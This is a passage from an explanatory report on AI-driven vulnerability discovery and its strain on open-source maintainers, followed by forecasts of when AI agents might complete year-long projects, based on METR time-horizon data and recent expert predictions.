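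The programme, which had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019, ended on 1 February 2026. By late January, curl had received 20 submissions that year, and none had revealed a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Stenberg hoped that removing the money would stop people from sending badly researched reports.

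By April, the bad reports had almost disappeared, but the total number of reports had doubled. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* reports that curl received about one submission a day, compared with one every 50 hours in 2025. Between 15% and 16% described a real vulnerability, and another 30% described an ordinary bug. Over a full year, that would be about 57 real vulnerabilities, compared with about 9 at the 2025 rate.

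In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better tools and lists 27 other projects that have seen it, so the end of the bounty probably wasn't the main cause. The list includes the Linux kernel, whose maintainers had also complained of vague AI-assisted reports.

Good reports take maintainers more time than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to understand a plausible report, decide whether it describes a vulnerability and work out a repair. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report, although the repair itself is usually quick. At six hours each, one report a day would take 42 hours a week, more than a full-time job. Much of curl's security team does this work in its spare time.

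In October, the project began requiring people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, keeping only more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage, and hopes outsiders will help assess and fix the flaws. Attackers can read the public reports too, but curl had rated more than 90% of submissions in recent years below high severity.

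Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects suggestions to ignore AI-generated reports. He writes that the reports are now usually accurate, though much too long, and that a real flaw endangers users regardless of who found it.

Companies have patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Companies using another Anthropic tool to search their own code had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to repair their own code directly, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process. The two groups of flaws may also differ in how hard they are to repair.

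OpenAI's Patch the Planet, launched in June 2026, tries to supply some of the missing labor. Engineers from Trail of Bits work with maintainers to decide what needs attention, then check every finding before a maintainer sees it. They also remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and write patches. The first round covered 19 open-source projects, found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted. OpenAI says its models produce "a high volume of false positives", but gives no rate.

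Patch the Planet takes nearly the opposite approach to OSS Scanner, which leaves the checking to maintainers. It saves maintainers more time per report, but it can only grow as fast as OpenAI can find and pay engineers. OSS Scanner can cover far more projects. A project with enough staff may prefer to see every possible vulnerability the model flags, but 45 unchecked reports in a single email could do more harm than good for a project with one tired volunteer.

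When a flaw is found before release, maintainers can fix it without having to persuade users to install an update. AISLE found four flaws in development versions of OpenSSL, and the maintainers fixed them before they reached users. OpenAI found three in Chrome's JavaScript engine within days of their introduction. Such flaws usually don't receive a CVE, so CVE counts leave out what may be the most useful work these systems do.

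### How much depends on the model

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model's security skills too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that the model finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust it without providing the details.

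Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In curl, however, Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May, and the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over the model was mostly marketing.

Neither is a fair comparison of models. Mozilla may have searched more thoroughly the second time, and Elektroniktidningen notes that Firefox is a much larger program than curl. Other AI tools had already helped curl's developers remove 200 to 300 bugs, which left fewer for Mythos Preview to find. Stenberg also gave his verdict in May, before Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in curl in the autumn. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week* that curl joined OSS Scanner because of that report.

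Heelan's experiment separates the effects of the model and the choice of code more cleanly, though with older models. Given the 3,300 lines that contained the flaw, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. Given 12,000 lines, o3 found it in one run. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker model, did at least as well with the shorter code as o3 did with the longer code, although the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance.

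This supports the idea that a cheap model can find some of the same flaws as an expensive one if someone points it at the right code. But Heelan knew where the flaw was, and finding the right place is a large part of a real search. A fair test of small models would give them the whole program and count the false alarms. Searching widely with cheap models and checking the results with a strong one might still cost less than using the strong model throughout.

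### What attackers can do with the same tools

Attackers can use the same methods. HotHardware reports that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using a zero-day exploit developed with AI. One confirmed case is weak evidence of how common such attacks are, because victims often can't tell how an attacker found a flaw or wrote an exploit.

VulnCheck has evidence of attacks on only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. One, in the publishing software Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck uses the low number to question Anthropic's warnings about danger, but the number could also mean that the programme is working, since Anthropic reports flaws so that maintainers can repair them. The count also excludes flaws that attackers found themselves and never reported.

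There is better evidence that different people find the same flaws. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the HAProxy software, says in Elektroniktidningen that projects are giving up secrecy periods for flaws found with widely available tools, because someone else may publish the same flaw the next day. OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox that Mozilla patched two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw, which suggests that several had been relying on the same flaw.

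If independent searches often find the same flaws, a long queue of unpatched reports is dangerous even when every report stays secret. Attackers also avoid much of the work that slows defenders, such as convincing a maintainer, agreeing on a severity rating and writing a fix that doesn't break the program for other users. They can test candidates on their own copy of the software and ignore the hundreds that fail, because they need only one that works against a system they want to enter.

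## Forecasts of agents that work for months or years

Agents have finished a few projects that would take one person many months, such as Carlini's compiler, but only where people supplied precise specifications and ready-made tests. Most forecasts of when agents might manage ordinary projects of that length start from METR's time horizon.

### From a working week to a working year

Suppose that the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long:

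log₂(2,000 / 40) ≈ 5.6 doublings

If agents' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year about 20 months after November 2026, in the summer of 2028. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030.

The starting point is an estimate. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived this range from Anthropic's internal capability index, without testing the models on tasks of that length. The table shows how the wait changes with other starting points.

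| Horizon today | Wait at a 3.6-month doubling time | Wait at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 25 months | 49 months |
| 40 hours | 20 months | 40 months |
| 100 hours | 16 months | 30 months |

All these figures assume a 50% success rate, tasks that a program can check, and a trend that continues unbroken. Requiring a higher success rate can delay the forecast by many years. The rough calculation from OpenAI's usage records gave an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which had grown by about 30% in seven months. At that pace, it would take almost 20 years to reach 2,000 hours. The 50% horizon from the same records was 2.2 hours and had grown 2.6-fold in seven months, so it would reach 2,000 hours in about four years. Seven months of data from one company can't support forecasts this long, so the two estimates only illustrate how much the success rate matters.

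The kind of task matters almost as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and considers a factor well above 100 plausible. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If the horizon on METR's tasks were 40 hours, it would be 800 hours on easily checked software tasks and 13 to 20 hours on a company's everyday tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working year in about five months on easily checked software tasks and in two years or slightly more on everyday tasks.

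Redwood Research also says the gap between benchmark and company tasks doesn't seem to be growing quickly, whereas Naam says it is growing constantly. Both could be right, because Naam compares horizons at 80% success, which have barely changed in OpenAI's records.

### The case for faster growth

METR's horizon has doubled about every four months in recent years, faster than over the whole period since 2019. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could shrink further. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the horizon would grow from 40 to 2,000 hours in about 13 months, instead of the 20 it would take at a constant doubling time.

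METR's investigation of Anthropic provides the main evidence for such a loop. METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research accelerates itself until AI far surpasses people. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026.

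They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. This isn't the same as a 2,000-hour horizon, but a company could hardly dismiss its researchers if its agents couldn't carry projects that last for months. The group used several methods:

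| What the method extends | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| "Research taste", or skill in judging which ideas are worth pursuing | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed gained with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

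The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent because they draw heavily on data from Anthropic and on METR's interpretation of it. The group warns that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

Toby Ord disputes the acceleration itself. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Ord attributes part of it to Claude Mythos's much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Once that jump is allowed for, Anthropic's scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would fall from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.3. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact.

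All these measurements cover tasks that are easy to grade. METR notes that this could also hide progress, because mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even as AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### The case for slower growth

Training has improved partly because companies spend several times more on computing each year, but they will eventually run short of money, chips or electricity. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow, which would slow progress, not counting any help from AI. Reinforcement learning may also have given a one-time boost. A company could expand it much faster than its total computing budget while it used only a small share of that budget, but can't once it uses a large share. If each doubling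 took 20% longer than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the working year would be about 32 months away.

Better methods can make up for some of the missing compute. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. The forecast was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 4-fold improvement and 200% to a 243-fold one. However, researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage could eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

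METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez reports that METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and ideas, and found none likely to become a bottleneck within a year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's finding also covers only a year, which is shorter than the 20 months in the simple extrapolation.

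Growth that looks exponential can also be the early part of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. In the usual formula,

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − horizon / ceiling)

If the time horizon followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours, it would still be growing at 90% of its initial rate when it reached 40 hours. The doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 to 4 months, a change that could easily be lost in the noise of METR's measurements. Yet agents would never reach 2,000 hours. The same data would fit a ceiling of 400,000 hours about as well. Until growth has clearly slowed, a fitted S-curve is therefore poor evidence of where the ceiling is, and a good exponential fit is poor evidence that there is no ceiling.

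Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature, so claims of exponential progress or of a "wall" depend on the measure chosen. This weakens the argument that Anthropic's capability index shows progress doubling in speed. It weakens the extrapolation to a working year less, because the starting point and the target are both measured in hours of human work.

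The cost of long runs is a weaker argument for a slowdown than it seems, because companies evidently pay large sums for agents when they think the results are worth it. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million, compared with $300,000 for 2,000 hours of a person's work at $150 an hour.

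Money becomes the limit when further spending brings little improvement, as happened in METR's speedrun. According to The Decoder, the contest's human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent on a year-long research project would likewise need to keep coming up with new ideas after many failures.

The objection that **feedback is scarce** is harder to dismiss. Newsroom America notes that success is slow to confirm in some work, such as choosing a new research direction. If an attempt takes a year to judge, the developer gets one score after a year, when the model is already out of date. Optimists can answer that an agent might not need training on year-long tasks if it can divide them into shorter ones.

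### Does a year of work need a year-long horizon?

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that longer projects are easier to divide among workers. Several people can't sensibly share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on what the last one revealed, but a team can divide a month-long project and nearly always divides one that takes years. Many large software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

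Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project so that workers can do without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. If planning a year-long project also took a third of the project's length, the managing agent would need a horizon of about 670 hours rather than 2,000. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the wait for such an agent would fall from 20 months to about 15.

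The word "consistently" matters because a working year contains 25 tasks of 80 hours. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each task and no way to catch and repeat failures, its chance of completing them all is about 1 in 33 million. With a 95% chance on each, it is about 28%. The plan therefore needs either a much higher success rate than METR's usual 50% or a reliable way to check each part.

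Some work may not divide into smaller tasks. Cotra's example is a mathematician who struggles with one problem for a year before finding the answer. A software project usually has clearer boundaries between tasks, but someone still has to notice when the original division was wrong.

Cotra's colleague Tom proposes measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A 2,000-hour project that a team could finish in 200 hours would then be much closer to what agents can do now. On this view, the horizon measured in one person's working time should start to grow faster than exponentially, because very long tasks would be only slightly harder than moderately long ones.

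### What forecasters expect

Most recent forecasts concern the automation of AI research or software engineering rather than a 2,000-hour task. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) uses the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives his own forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

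| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 14 January 2026 | 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026 | Median 24 hours; 20th to 80th percentile, 15 to 40 hours |
| Cotra, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February | The same | Over 100 hours |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, first-quarter update | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
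| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | AI companies build superintelligence within a year | About one in three |

The November forecasts agree partly because the forecasters were responding to the same METR report. They also read each other's work, so their four short timelines are much weaker evidence than four independent studies would be.

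The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and more confidence in the model behind them. By November, one report had led the group to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027. Updating on strong evidence is sensible, but a forecast that can move this far in three months is uncertain by at least that much.

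### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra's January forecast can't be checked until the end of December, but Cotra abandoned it within weeks because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, more than twice the previous best. The original median was 24 hours, and the revised figure is over 100. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours would make the original forecast the closer one, but that estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.

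Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, without people, by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely, since people still supply most of the central ideas at OpenAI. But if it doesn't happen, that alone won't show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) described arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress, such as an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. For 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and he now says METR's report showed that he was seriously wrong.

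Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that the measurable predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* had come true at about 65% of the expected pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Yet the same group now says that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam, by contrast, calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks agents can complete by more than a factor of 100. Acceleration can be ahead of the scenario even if task length is behind, because agents can speed up a company's research by assisting people well before they can do a month's work alone.

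### Testing a year of work

Testing agents directly on year-long tasks would give better evidence than another extrapolation, but it would be slow and expensive. Having three people attempt each of 30 such tasks would cost about $27 million at $150 an hour. If the best agents' horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold while those people worked. Their times could still be used to evaluate later models, unless the solutions became public and ended up in training data.

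An agent might finish a year's worth of programming in days or weeks, but it can't hurry customers, suppliers or a slow experiment. On tasks that depend on them, a new model would probably replace the agent before anyone knew whether it had succeeded. Results already lag on much shorter tasks, and METR says that because of its limited capacity, it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model.

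Comparable projects are also scarce, because companies rarely do the same year-long job from the same starting point. If five of ten projects succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Estimating how long tasks take people would cost less than paying people to do them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher would need for each task without AI, but acknowledges that "we have no ground truth". Evaluators could check such estimates against finished company projects with good records of the hours people spent.

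They could also test separately the parts of long work that short tasks leave out:

- Replay a finished project. An agent receives the files and messages up to a certain date and has to choose what to do next. Evaluators already know how the main options turned out, so they don't have to wait. The project must be private, so that the agent can't know the outcome.
- Replace the agent every few days with a fresh copy that has only the project's files, then check whether it still follows a restriction from the first week.
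- Have one agent divide a large project and others complete the parts from its written briefs. This would test Cotra's argument directly.
- Raise the budget in stages and measure whether the work keeps improving, as METR did with the speedrun.
- Add the pressures of a real project. Transformer lists several that METR acknowledges are largely missing from its tasks, including other agents, scarce resources and penalties for mistakes.

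An agent that does well on each stage of a project could still fail to complete the whole project. If it completed each of twelve month-long stages 95% of the time, and failures were independent, it would complete the full year 54% of the time. The true rate would probably be lower, because in a replay the agent starts each stage from work that people have left in order, whereas over a real year it would have to build on its own earlier work.
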